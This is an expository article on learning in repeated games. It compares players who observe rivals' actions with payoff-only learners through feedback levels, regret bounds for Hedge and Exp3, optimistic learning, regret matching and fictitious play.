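# Do players who observe each other's actions learn faster than players who see only their own payoffs?

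## What the two kinds of learner see, and what it means to learn faster

Learning in games is the study, shared by economics and machine learning, of how players change their behaviour when they face the same strategic situation repeatedly. Textbook game theory usually analyses the choices of players who know the game they are in. Theories of learning also cover players who may not know the payoffs, or even that anyone else is present, and describe what behaviour they reach by trial and error and how long it takes.

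Some players learn a rival's action along with their own result. A company can look up a competitor's price, and a bidder in an online advertising auction can see the winning bid. Both examples come from *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026). A ride-sharing firm, by contrast, may see how a competitor's day turned out without knowing how the competitor matched riders with drivers, as Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) point out in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*.

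An observing learner chooses its actions using the other players' past actions as well as its own payoffs. A payoff-only learner uses only its own past actions and the payoffs they brought. One would expect the observing learner to learn faster, since it can always ignore the extra information. How much faster depends on the kind of game, the number of players, what the learner already knows about its own payoffs, and what counts as having learned.

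### The repeated game

The simplest setting is a matrix game between two players. The row player chooses one of m actions and the column player simultaneously chooses one of k, and the two choices determine what each player earns. The entry A(i, j) of the payoff matrix A is what the row player earns when the row player chooses i and the column player chooses j. In matching pennies, the usual small example, each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the column player gets the opposite payoff.

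| Row player's payoff | Rival shows heads | Rival shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row player shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Row player shows tails | −1 | +1 |

In repeated play, the same matrix applies in every round. Payoffs may be noisy, in which case A(i, j) is the average payoff from the pair (i, j).

A player with a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action and draws a new action from those probabilities each round. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. If the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y, the row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the sum of all the entries A(i, j), each weighted by the probability x(i)y(j) that the players choose actions i and j.

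A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players show heads half the time. If a player favors heads or tails, the opponent can exploit it. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε (epsilon), a small number, by changing only their own strategy.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every such game has a value V. The row player has a strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least V whatever the opponent does, and the column player has one that holds the row player's expected payoff to at most V. In matching pennies, V is 0.

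Common-interest games are at the other extreme. All players receive the same payoff, and the difficulty is coordinating. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses one in which two agents each earn 10 if they settle on a matching pair of actions and nothing otherwise. Some papers use the name more broadly. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) calls a game with identical payoffs a team, and uses "common interest" for any game with some joint policies that every player strictly prefers to all the rest. Potential games are a broader class that includes games with identical payoffs. In a potential game, there is a single function of the joint action such that whenever one player alone switches actions, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the function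 does.

Some learning rules reach only a looser kind of equilibrium, called a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no player gains by departing from the action drawn for it. In Claus and Boutilier's coordination game, if one coin that both agents can see decides which of the two matching pairs they play, neither agent gains by departing from its assigned action, and each earns 10 every time. If they toss separate coins, they are still in a Nash equilibrium, because both actions are equally good against a coin toss, but each earns only 5 on average. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' draws are independent.

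### Levels of feedback

After each round, a learner with full feedback knows what each of its actions would have earned. A learner with informed feedback sees the payoff of the action it took and the opponent's action, but does not know the payoff matrix. A learner with uninformed feedback sees only the payoff of the action it took. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the terms "informed" and "uninformed" because earlier papers had rarely specified which of the two they meant.

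Suppose the row player in matching pennies shows heads, heads, tails, and the rival shows heads, tails, tails. Nobody has told the row player what game it is playing. Its record of the three rounds would look like this.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened (row player, rival) | heads, heads | heads, tails | tails, tails |
| Full feedback | heads +1, tails −1 | heads −1, tails +1 | heads −1, tails +1 |
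| Informed feedback | heads against heads, +1 | heads against tails, −1 | tails against tails, +1 |
| Uninformed feedback | heads, +1 | heads, −1 | tails, +1 |

With full feedback, the player can immediately calculate what each action would have earned. Playing heads in every round would have earned −1 in total, and playing tails would have earned +1, the same as the player actually earned. The uninformed player knows that heads averaged 0 over two tries and that tails earned 1 in a single try. It cannot tell whether heads gave a different payoff the second time because the rival switched actions or because the payoffs are noisy.

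The informed player is in an odd position halfway. It has seen three of the four cells of the matrix. It can work out that tails would have earned +1 in round 2, because round 3 showed what tails earns against tails. But it cannot say what tails would have earned in round 1, since it has never played tails against heads. If the payoffs are noisy, one visit to a cell is not enough either. The natural remedy is to keep an average for each cell, and *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) writes it as

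Â(i, j) = (sum of the payoffs in rounds where the pair was (i, j)) ÷ (number of such rounds).

The error of such an average shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. But the learner picks only the row, so an opponent can withhold some columns or play them very rarely. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) identifies this as the obstacle to exploring the matrix evenly.

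Papers differ in how much information they count as full feedback. In the table's version, the player sees one column of payoffs, showing what each action would have earned against the action the rival actually took. Much of the theory assumes gradient feedback, which in a matrix game is the expected payoff of each action against the rival's mixed strategy. Hait and colleagues remark that this may be too much to assume in many applications. In Maiti and colleagues, "full information" means that the player sees a noisy copy of the entire matrix every round, along with the column the rival chose.

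### Knowing the payoffs and seeing the actions

A player who knows its own payoff function and sees the rival's action has full feedback, because it can work out what each of its own actions would have earned. If the rival played column j of the payoff matrix, the player reads those payoffs down that column. A player who sees the rival's action but does not know the function learns only the payoff it received and which cell of the matrix it came from.

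In a game with ten actions on each side, a player with full feedback, who knows the payoff function, gets ten exact payoffs from every round. The informed player gets one noisy sample from one of a hundred cells, and the uninformed player gets the same sample without knowing which cell it came from. Seeing the rival's action accounts only for the step from uninformed to informed. By this count, the step from informed to full feedback is at least as large.

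Conversely, a player may know its payoffs without seeing the rival's action. Sometimes it can infer the action from the payoff. In matching pennies without noise, for example, a player who shows heads and loses knows that the rival showed tails. This inference fails when payoffs are noisy or several columns give the same payoff. Maiti and colleagues study an extreme case, in which a learner sees a noisy payoff matrix every round but never finds out which column the rival chose. This learner ends up knowing the payoffs very well. Even so, the paper proves that in some two-by-two games its shortfall against the value of the game grows like the square root of the number of rounds, while a learner who also sees the column can do far better. Seeing the rival's actions therefore helps a player learn about the rival as well as the payoffs.

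Many comparisons of the two kinds of learner change both whether a learner sees its rivals' actions and whether it knows its own payoff function. In Talebi's (2013) overview of the field, *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, one learner has the full history of everyone's actions and its own payoff function, while the other has only its own actions and the payoffs it realised. If two such rules learn at different speeds, we cannot tell from that difference alone which missing information caused it.

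Experiments with people have had a related problem, because players may also see what their opponent earns. Mookherjee and Sopher (1994), in *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, told one group about the opponent's past choices and payoffs and withheld this information from the other. The two groups played significantly differently, but the design does not show whether the information about choices or about payoffs was responsible. Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe (1994), in *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games*, separated the two in a three-person version of matching pennies. Average play agreed with equilibrium when players saw the full history of play, even without complete information about payoffs.

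Restricting attention to a special class of games can give each player information about the other's payoffs. In a two-person zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows its own payoff function also knows the opponent's, which is the same function with the sign reversed. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) make this point in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* and extend it to two-person potential games.

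A clean comparison keeps the payoff function unknown to both kinds of learner and varies only what they see of the other players. Claus and Boutilier made this comparison for cooperative games in 1998. The comparison of how fast actual play settles in zero-sum games is much more recent. It relies on *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025), where the learner doesn't see the opponent's actions, and on work by Hait and colleagues, where the learner does.

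### The names in the literature

The terms come from separate fields, and one of the main ones, "uncoupled", now has two incompatible meanings. Hart and Mas-Colell called a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. The player may still respond to what the others do and use all of its own payoff function. They justified this definition in a footnote on the grounds that what other players do is much easier to observe than why they do it. In their continuous-time model, a player responds to the others' current mixed strategies, which is more information than a single action could reveal.

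Fiegel and colleagues use "uncoupled" for players who learn without communicating and without seeing each other's actions. A learner who observes a rival's actions is therefore uncoupled under the 2003 definition but not under the 2025 one. An example is a player who uses fictitious play, which means best-responding to the record of the rival's past actions.

An impossibility result for Hart and Mas-Colell's wide class also covers the payoff-only rules of the same form, because the class includes them. But a speed limit for the narrow class of Fiegel and colleagues does not apply to players who observe each other's actions. Fiegel and colleagues point out that such players could estimate the matrix entry by entry, provided each action keeps coming up often enough, and the limit would no longer hold.

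When "uncoupled" keeps its older, wider meaning, the stricter condition has several other names. Talebi calls a rule completely uncoupled, or payoff-based, if it depends only on the player's own past actions and realised payoffs. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, use the term "radically uncoupled". Under their rule, the player occasionally departs from its current strategy and picks an action at random. After a long stretch of play, it compares the average payoff from these departures with the average from ordinary play, and if some action did markedly better, it draws a new strategy. A player who knew its payoff function and saw the opponent's actions could calculate how well each action would have done without experimenting.

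Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has its own terms for the two kinds of learner. Yongacoglu and colleagues credit Claus and Boutilier with popularising them. An independent learner stores its own action and the reward. A joint-action learner also stores the other agents' actions, and keeps a running estimate of how often each of them picks each action.

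| Term | Knows its own payoff function | Sees the others' actions | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled (older sense) | yes | yes | Hart and Mas-Colell; Talebi |
| Uncoupled (newer sense) | no | no | Fiegel and colleagues |
| Completely or radically uncoupled, payoff-based | no | no | Talebi; Foster and Young |
| Joint-action learner | no | yes | Claus and Boutilier |
| Independent learner | no | no | Claus and Boutilier |
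| Informed | no | yes | Ito and colleagues |
| Uninformed | no | no | Ito and colleagues |

The term "bandit feedback" needs similar care. It means only that the learner does not find out what its other actions would have earned. Fiegel and colleagues use it for a setting where the opponent's action stays hidden, while *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (2026) uses it for one where both players see every action played.

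### Measures of speed

Some measures of learning are based on a player's total earnings, and others on how close the players' strategies are to equilibrium. A learner can do well on one measure and badly on another.

External regret is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned over the whole history than the learner did. For the row player after T rounds it is

max over i of Σ A(i, j_t) − Σ A(i_t, j_t),

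where i_t and j_t are the actions in round t and the sums run over all rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per round goes to zero. The comparison holds the rival's sequence of actions fixed, which is a little artificial, because a rival who adapts would have played differently against a different learner.

Nash regret instead compares the learner's total payoff with a fixed benchmark. It is T·V minus that payoff, where T is the number of rounds and V is the game's equilibrium value. In expectation, it never exceeds external regret, because the equilibrium strategy would have earned at least V per round against anything the opponent did.

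Nash regret and external regret can differ greatly. In rock-paper-scissors, whose value is 0, a learner that always mixes equally among the three moves has an expected payoff of 0 in every round, so its Nash regret is 0. But if the opponent always plays paper, the learner's external regret after T rounds is T, because scissors would have won every time. Whether this learner has failed depends on whether its task was to be safe or to exploit a weak opponent. Maiti and colleagues argue that Nash regret better describes self-interested players, because an opponent can force external regret of order √T on a good learner in rock-paper-scissors only by playing so badly that its own losses grow in proportion to T. They compare such an opponent to a firm that could have had half the market but settles for a quarter to spoil its competitor's record.

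Ito and colleagues use a still weaker measure, pure-strategy maximin regret, which compares the learner's payoff with the most that any single action guarantees in the worst case. When the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, this equals Nash regret. In matching pennies, either action can lose every round, so the benchmark is −1 and very easy to meet. Internal regret is a more demanding measure. For each pair of actions, it measures how much the player would have gained by replacing every past use of one with the other. If all players keep internal regret low, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, as Talebi recounts.

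Regret is a property of one player and makes sense against any opponent. Distance from equilibrium concerns all the players together, and theorems about it usually assume self-play, where everyone runs the same prescribed rule. In zero-sum games the standard measure is the exploitability gap (also "duality gap"), the sum of what the two players could gain by best-responding to each other:

gap(x, y) = max over i of (Ay)(i) − min over j of (xᵀA)(j).

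The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the row player shows heads with probability p and the column player with probability q, the gap is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|. It ranges from 0, when both show heads with probability 1/2, to 2, when both play a pure strategy.

But which strategies should go into the formula? Average-iterate convergence means that the time-averages of the strategies approach equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence means that the strategies actually played do. The average has a direct tie to regret. Write x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies over T rounds, and measure each player's external regret in expected payoffs. When one adds the two regrets, the payoffs the players actually got cancel, because one's gain was the other's loss, and what remains is

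row player's regret + column player's regret = T × gap(x̄, ȳ).

If two players' regrets grow like √T, their average gap shrinks like 1/√T. The identity gives no information about the strategies they use at any one moment.

In matching pennies, average play can be at equilibrium while the strategies in use are far from it. Suppose each player best-responds to the other's previous action, starting from heads and heads. The row player, who wants to match, stays with heads, while the column player, who wants to differ, switches to tails. The row player then switches to tails, and the column player switches back to heads a round later. Writing the row player's action first, play goes (heads, heads), (heads, tails), (tails, tails), (tails, heads) and then repeats. After every four rounds, each player has shown heads exactly half the time, so average play is at equilibrium, and both external regret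 and Nash regret are zero for both players. Yet the gap of the strategies in use is 2 in every round, the largest possible value, and an outsider who noticed the pattern could take either player's place and win every time.

Milder forms of this appear in simulations and in experiments with people. Talebi simulated matching pennies with regret matching, a rule in which players switch actions in proportion to their internal regret. The long-run frequencies converged, but averages over windows of 200 rounds remained unstable. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports experiments in which fixed pairs of subjects played three-by-three games with one mixed equilibrium. Average play came close to that equilibrium in every treatment, although the data contained strong cycles.

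The average strategy is enough for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium. Fiegel and colleagues say an algorithm has output convergence when it can report a good pair of strategies at any time while playing something else. The last iterate matters when the play itself has consequences. For example, customers pay the price a firm charges today, not its average price over the year. The last iterate also matters when a neural network represents the strategy, because nobody quite knows how to average it. Random-iterate convergence, where the average of the gaps goes to zero, lies between average-iterate and last-iterate convergence. Best-iterate convergence requires only that the smallest gap so far go to zero, which can happen while the time-averaged strategies stay far from equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence implies both random-iterate and best-iterate convergence.

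Outside zero-sum games, learning speed is usually measured by the number of rounds before the players reach an ε-equilibrium. Some convergence theorems don't give this number. Foster and Young prove that under their rule, with suitable settings, play in any finite two-person game is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at all sufficiently late times, but this result doesn't bound how many rounds that takes.

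When a theorem does give a rate, we can calculate how many rounds the players need, and a small change in the exponent can greatly increase that number. If the gap after t rounds is 1/√t, the players need 100 rounds to reduce it to 0.1 and 10,000 to reduce it to 0.01. If the gap is 1/t^(1/4), they need 10,000 rounds to reach 0.1 and 100 million to reach 0.01.

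## The price of not knowing what other actions would have earned

A player who sees what every action would have earned can find a better one without playing it, while a player who sees only its own payoff has to try each action to learn about it and earns less when a trial goes badly. The learning rules Hedge and Exp3 allow a direct comparison, because Exp3 is Hedge with estimates in place of the payoffs the player doesn't see.

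Suppose a learner has K actions and plays T rounds, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. Let x_i be the payoff that action i earns, or would have earned, in the current round. In a game, x_i depends on the rival's action, but neither rule uses that fact. Both rules' guarantees hold for any sequence of payoffs.

### Hedge and Exp3

Under Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, the learner keeps a weight w_i for each action i. All weights start at 1. In every round, the learner does the following.

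1. It picks action i with probability p_i = w_i ÷ (sum of all weights).
2. It observes x_1, …, x_K, the payoffs of all K actions.
3. It multiplies each weight w_i by exp(η·x_i), where η (eta) is a small positive number called the learning rate.

An action's weight is therefore the exponential of η times the total payoff it would have earned so far. The learner overreacts to recent luck if η is large and is slow to abandon a bad action if η is small.

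*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) adapts Hedge to a gambler who faces K slot machines and sees only the payoff of the machine just played. The adapted rule, Exp3, adds a parameter to Hedge, γ (gamma), which is the share of play that is purely random.

1. The learner picks action i with probability p_i = (1 − γ)·w_i ÷ (sum of all weights) + γ/K.
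2. It receives the payoff of the action it picked, and sees nothing else.
3. It sets the estimate x̂_i to x_i/p_i for the action it picked and to 0 for every other action.
4. It multiplies each weight w_i by exp(γ·x̂_i/K).

The random share protects the learner from abandoning an action that started badly and would have paid well later.

Dividing by p_i in step 3 is called importance weighting. If the learner plays an action one round in ten, it credits that action with ten times the payoff whenever it does play it, to make up for the nine rounds in which it credited nothing. The estimate is right on average, because

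expected x̂_i = p_i·(x_i/p_i) + (1 − p_i)·0 = x_i.

So the estimate is unbiased whatever the rival is doing. Its variance is another matter:

variance of x̂_i = x_i²·(1/p_i − 1).

Suppose an action pays 0.6. If the learner plays it half the time, the estimate of its payoff is either 0 or 1.2, and the variance is 0.36. If the learner plays it once in a hundred rounds, the estimate is 0 in ninety-nine of them and 60 in the other, and the variance is about 36. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

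In an example round of matching pennies, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the row player starts with equal weights, and the rival shows heads. With η = 0.1, a Hedge player raises its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.525, whichever side it showed. An Exp3 player has the same learning rate and, for simplicity, no random share. If it showed heads, it won, its estimate for heads is 2, and its probability of heads rises to 0.55. If it showed tails, it lost, both estimates are 0, and its probability of heads stays at 0.5. On average, its probability of heads rises as much as the Hedge player's.

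### How much regret each rule allows

One calculation covers both rules. It is tidier with losses, ℓ_i = 1 − x_i, and it works without the random share γ. Let W be the sum of the weights, each now equal to exp(−η × the action's estimated total loss). Since e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 for z ≥ 0, and ln(1 + z) ≤ z, the sum changes in each round by

ln(new W / old W) ≤ −η·Σ p_i·ℓ̂_i + (η²/2)·Σ p_i·ℓ̂_i².

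Add this up over all T rounds. At the end, W is at least as large as the weight of the best single action, and at the start it was K. Rearranging gives, in expectation,

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) × (sum over rounds of Σ p_i·ℓ̂_i²).

Everything that separates the two learners is in the last sum. Under Hedge, ℓ̂_i is the true loss, so Σ p_i·ℓ_i² is at most 1 per round. Under Exp3, ℓ̂_i² is ℓ_i²/p_i² with probability p_i and otherwise 0, so the expected value of p_i·ℓ̂_i² is ℓ_i², and the sum can be as large as K. A rare action has a wild estimate, but the learner seldom plays it, and the two effects cancel so that each action contributes at most 1. Choosing the best η in each case gives

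- Hedge: regret ≤ √(2T ln K)
- Exp3: regret ≤ √(2TK ln K).

For K = 10 and T = 10,000, these come to about 215 and 679, or 0.021 and 0.068 per round. The ratio is √K, a little over 3. The Exp3 learner sees only one in K payoffs, and it needs K times as many rounds, here ten times as many, to guarantee the same regret per round.

| | What the learner sees | Bound on regret | K = 10, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
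| Hedge, calculation above | all K payoffs | √(2T ln K) | 215 |
| Hedge, sharper inequality | all K payoffs | √(T ln K / 2) | 107 |
| Exp3, calculation above | own payoff | √(2TK ln K) | 679 |
| Exp3, as Auer and colleagues state it | own payoff | 2.63·√(TK ln K) | 1,262 |
| Tsallis-INF | own payoff | 4·√(KT) + 1 | 1,266 |
| Lower bound for every rule | own payoff | √(KT) / 20 | 16 |

Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF rule has a guarantee of order √(KT), without the logarithm, which is the best known order for a payoff-only learner. It uses the same importance-weighted estimates, but an action's probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the action drops behind. The constant in the table follows from a bound in Ito and colleagues' 2026 paper for payoffs between −1 and 1. With constants included, this guarantee is better than √(2TK ln K) only for games with more than about 3,000 actions,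 so the improvement is mostly of theoretical interest for small games.

Auer and colleagues proved that no rule using only a player's own payoffs can guarantee regret of lower order than √(KT), where K is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. Suppose nine of ten slot machines pay 1 with probability one half and the tenth pays slightly more often. Over 10,000 rounds, some machine, possibly the better one, gets at most 1,000 plays. The average payoff over 1,000 plays has a standard error of about 0.016, so the gambler can easily miss an advantage of 0.03. A gambler who misses it loses an average of 0.03 in almost every round, or roughly 300 in total, which is close to the √(KT) value of 316.

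The proof has to allow for gamblers who do somewhat better than this, and its constant is small. At K = 10, the lower bound on a payoff-only learner's regret is 16, well below Hedge's guarantee of 107. The lower bound exceeds Hedge's guarantee only when there are about 1,500 actions or more. The theorems therefore establish how the disadvantage grows with the number of actions, but not how large it is in small games.

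The bounds for Exp3 also concern average regret over many runs. Regret in a single run can be much higher, because the summed estimates are noisy. The usual fix is to add a bonus to each estimate, largest for the actions the learner rarely plays, so that the estimates tend to be too high. Auer and colleagues use a more elaborate rule of this kind to keep regret to the order √(KT ln(KT/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

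In the worst case, an informed learner, who also sees the rival's action, does no better than one who sees only their own payoffs. If the rival has only one action, observing it gives no information, and the learner's problem is the same as choosing among K slot machines. Hait and colleagues therefore cite the same bandit lower bound, of order √(K/T) for the gap of average play, for learners who see the opponent's actions. Reducing √K to √(ln K) requires full feedback, and seeing the rival's action is not enough.

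### What low regret does for average play

In a two-player zero-sum game, regret bounds also limit how far the players' average strategies are from equilibrium, because the two players' regrets add up to T times the exploitability gap of those strategies. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) states this identity for payoff-only learners, using the expected average strategies because the learners' strategies depend on random draws.

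With ten actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, two Hedge players bring the gap to at most 0.043 after 10,000 rounds, and two Exp3 players to at most 0.136. To guarantee a gap of 0.01, Hedge players need about 184,000 rounds and Exp3 players about 1.84 million. Over T rounds, both bounds shrink at the order T^(−1/2), but not seeing what other actions would have earned makes the Exp3 bound larger by a factor that depends on the number of actions and not on T. Up to logarithmic factors, the Exp3 rate is the best possible in the worst case, even when the payoffs must come from a game.

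The link extends to some games with more players. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for zero-sum polymatrix games. In these games, each player plays a two-person game against every neighbour in a network, using the same strategy against all of them, and the payoffs of all players sum to zero. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) matches the order √(K/t) for the strategies in use, rather than their averages, when learners see each other's actions.

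Outside zero-sum games, if every player has low external regret, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over joint actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action, a weaker condition than Nash or correlated equilibrium. The regret per round again measures how far play remains from equilibrium.

### Predictable opponents

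The bound √(2T ln K) holds even if an adversary chooses the payoffs. Self-play has no such adversary. The other players use the same rule, which changes their play slowly, so an action that did well in the last round will probably do about as well in the next.

Optimistic Hedge exploits this with a very small change. The learner counts the most recent payoffs twice, once as history and once as a forecast of the coming round:

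p_i(t) is proportional to exp(η × (total payoff of action i through round t − 1 + its payoff in round t − 1)).

If the forecast is good, the learner has in effect seen the next round before choosing. Cai and colleagues restate a bound that Syrgkanis and colleagues proved in 2015:

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + η × (sum of squared changes in payoffs) − (1/(4η)) × (sum of squared changes in the learner's own strategy).

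The change in payoffs from one round to the next is the largest change in any action's expected payoff. The change in strategy is the total change in the probabilities of the actions.

In a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the row player's expected payoffs change between rounds by no more than the column player's strategy does. If we add the two players' bounds and set η = 1/2, each player's positive term cancels the other's negative term. The sum is then at most 4 ln K + 1, where the 1 covers the first round, when the players have nothing to forecast from. For ten actions this is about 10, regardless of the number of rounds T. The gap of average play is therefore at most about 10/T, so the players reach a gap of 0.01 in about 1,000 rounds, compared with 184,000 for ordinary Hedge.

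Each player's own regret also stays bounded. In a zero-sum game, the sum of the regrets is T times the duality gap of the average strategies, so it can't be negative. With a slightly smaller η, some of the negative term remains after the cancellation. This bounds the total movement of both strategies, which in turn bounds each player's regret.

This last step doesn't work in general games. One player can do far better than any fixed action would have, and that player's very negative regret can offset another player's large positive regret in the sum. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) traces the slow improvement in bounds for individual players, from T^(1/4) in 2015 to T^(1/6) for two players in 2020, log⁴T in 2021 and log T in 2022. Some of these improvements matter only over very long horizons. Ignoring other constants, log⁴T falls below √T only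 after about 200 billion rounds.

In 2026 Liu and colleagues removed the dependence on T by proving that every player's regret can stay below a constant in any finite game. Their method forecasts the next payoffs using as many layers of moving averages as there are players. The constant contains the factor (N + 1)^21 for N players, which is over 10 billion when N is 2, though they did not try to reduce the exponent. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, reduced the bound to 96·√N·(2 + ln K) for N players with K actions each, using a forecast based only on the previous round. For two players with ten actions this is 584. Plain Hedge guarantees lower regret than that for about the first 300,000 rounds, so the new bound, too, is useful mainly in long runs. For the much simpler Optimistic Hedge, *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge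 in General-Sum Games* (2026) gives a bound of order log T.

With a safeguard that lowers the learning rate when payoffs become erratic, the rule of Soleymani and Piliouras also keeps a player's regret of order √(T ln K) against any opponent. The safeguard never triggers when every player uses the rule.

### Why sampling noise gets in the way

All of these fast rates assume gradient feedback, meaning that each player sees the exact expected payoff of every action against the others' mixed strategies. Even a player who knows its own payoff matrix and watches the rival normally sees only one action drawn from the rival's strategy each round. In matching pennies at equilibrium, the payoffs the player calculates from these actions flip at random from round to round, even if the rival's probabilities stay fixed. Last round's payoffs then don't help predict the next round's, so the cancellation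 that kept regret constant fails.

For a payoff-only learner the problem is worse, because importance weighting adds noise. Suppose both players sit at the equilibrium of matching pennies, again with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The true expected payoffs are (1/2, 1/2) in every round, but the learner's estimates are (2, 0) after winning with heads, (0, 2) after winning with tails and (0, 0) after any loss. The squared change in the estimates averages 2.5 per round, while the true change is zero. This makes the second term in the bound for Optimistic Hedge grow in proportion to ηT. The learner has to shrink η to control that term, and regret returns to order √T.

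Better forecasts of a rival's actions do not, in general, make up for not knowing what other actions would have earned. A rival with only one action is perfectly predictable, but with noisy payoffs the learner's regret still has a lower bound of order √(KT), because the learner doesn't know the average payoffs of its own actions.

Some games are kinder. Ito and colleagues showed in their 2025 paper that if both players of a zero-sum game use Tsallis-INF, each one's regret is at most of order c₁·log T + √(c₂T), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. One version of c₂ is the number of actions the two players use in equilibrium, counted together, minus 2. In matching pennies it is 2, and the √T term remains. If the game has a single equilibrium and it is in pure strategies, c₂ is 0 and regret grows only logarithmically. In such a game each player soon faces a rival who nearly always does the same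 thing, so its own problem comes close to that of a gambler with fixed machines, where logarithmic regret is possible when the best machine is clearly better than the rest. The players don't have to know in advance that they are in such a game, and each keeps its √(KT) guarantee if the other plays arbitrarily. (Measured by Nash regret, an observing learner can achieve logarithmic growth in some games even against an arbitrary opponent.)

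### Regret matching with and without observation

The rules so far control external regret, but players have to control internal regret to reach correlated equilibria. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) presents a rule that does this with almost no computation. The player knows its own payoff function and sees everyone's actions.

After playing action j, the player calculates, for every other action k, how much more it would have earned by playing k in all the rounds where it played j. It divides this total by t, the number of rounds so far, to get the average regret R(j, k), and counts a negative result as zero. In the next round it switches to each k with probability R(j, k)/μ, where μ (mu) is a fixed large number, and otherwise plays j again. For example, suppose a player has just shown tails in round 20 of matching pennies (with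 payoffs of +1 and −1) and would have earned 4 more in total by showing heads every time it showed tails. Its average regret is 4/20 = 0.2, so with μ = 4 it switches to heads with probability 0.2/4 = 0.05.

If all players follow this rule, the frequencies of their joint actions converge with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria in any finite game, with any number of players. The chance of staying put matters for the proof because, without it, two players who start a coordination game on mismatched actions could both switch in every round and never match.

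Hart and Mas-Colell give no rate for this rule, but they do give one for a related rule in which the player solves a system of linear equations each round to find its probabilities. Under the related rule, expected regrets fall like 1/√t against any opponents. No rule can guarantee a faster rate in general, because if the others play fixed mixed strategies, the randomness of their draws already produces errors of that size. The simpler rule lacks this guarantee against all opponents, because an adversary who knows that a player is using it can keep the player's regrets positive. Regret matching has recently reappeared in research on speed, where Soleymani and Piliouras modified it to get their constant-regret rule.

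A year later, *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2001) gave a version for a player who sees only its own payoffs and doesn't even know how many other players there are. Such a player can't calculate what k would have earned in the rounds when it played j. Instead, it takes the rounds when it played k and multiplies each payoff by p(j)/p(k), the ratio of the probabilities it gave the two actions in that round. The player chooses k with probability p(k), so this importance weighting makes the payoffs of k count as often, on average, as if the player had chosen k whenever it chose j. To estimate the regret, the player subtracts what it earned with j from the sum of the reweighted payoffs and divides the difference by t.

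The frequencies of joint play again converge to the set of correlated equilibria, so players who see only their own payoffs reach the same kind of equilibrium as players who observe each other's actions. However, they have to experiment along the way. Under the original rule, a player never switches to an action that looks worse than its current one, and it doesn't need to experiment. A player who sees only its own payoffs has to keep trying every action, or it would have no data for estimating what the others would have earned. In the version Talebi sets out, each action other than the last one played gets a probability of at least δ/(m·t^γ) in round t, where m is the number of actions, δ is the initial rate of experimenting, and γ (unrelated to the γ in Exp3) lies between 0 and 1/4.

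The rate of experimentation therefore falls slowly. With γ = 0.24, it is still about a ninth of its starting value after 10,000 rounds. In a game where some action is always bad, these experiments alone keep the player's loss per round from shrinking faster than t^(−1/4), compared with t^(−1/2) for the related version of regret matching in which players observe each other's actions. Much of this delay comes from how this particular rule experiments rather than from the missing information. An Exp3 player also sees only its own payoffs, but its external regret per round falls at the rate t^(−1/2), apart from logarithms.

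## Learning from the record of rivals' actions: fictitious play

Fictitious play is one of the oldest learning rules for players who see each other's actions. George Brown proposed it in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria. Each player counts how often the rival has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the rival's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. If the rival has played column j a total of y(j) times, the row player picks the row i with the largest total

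A(i, 1)·y(1) + A(i, 2)·y(2) + … + A(i, k)·y(k).

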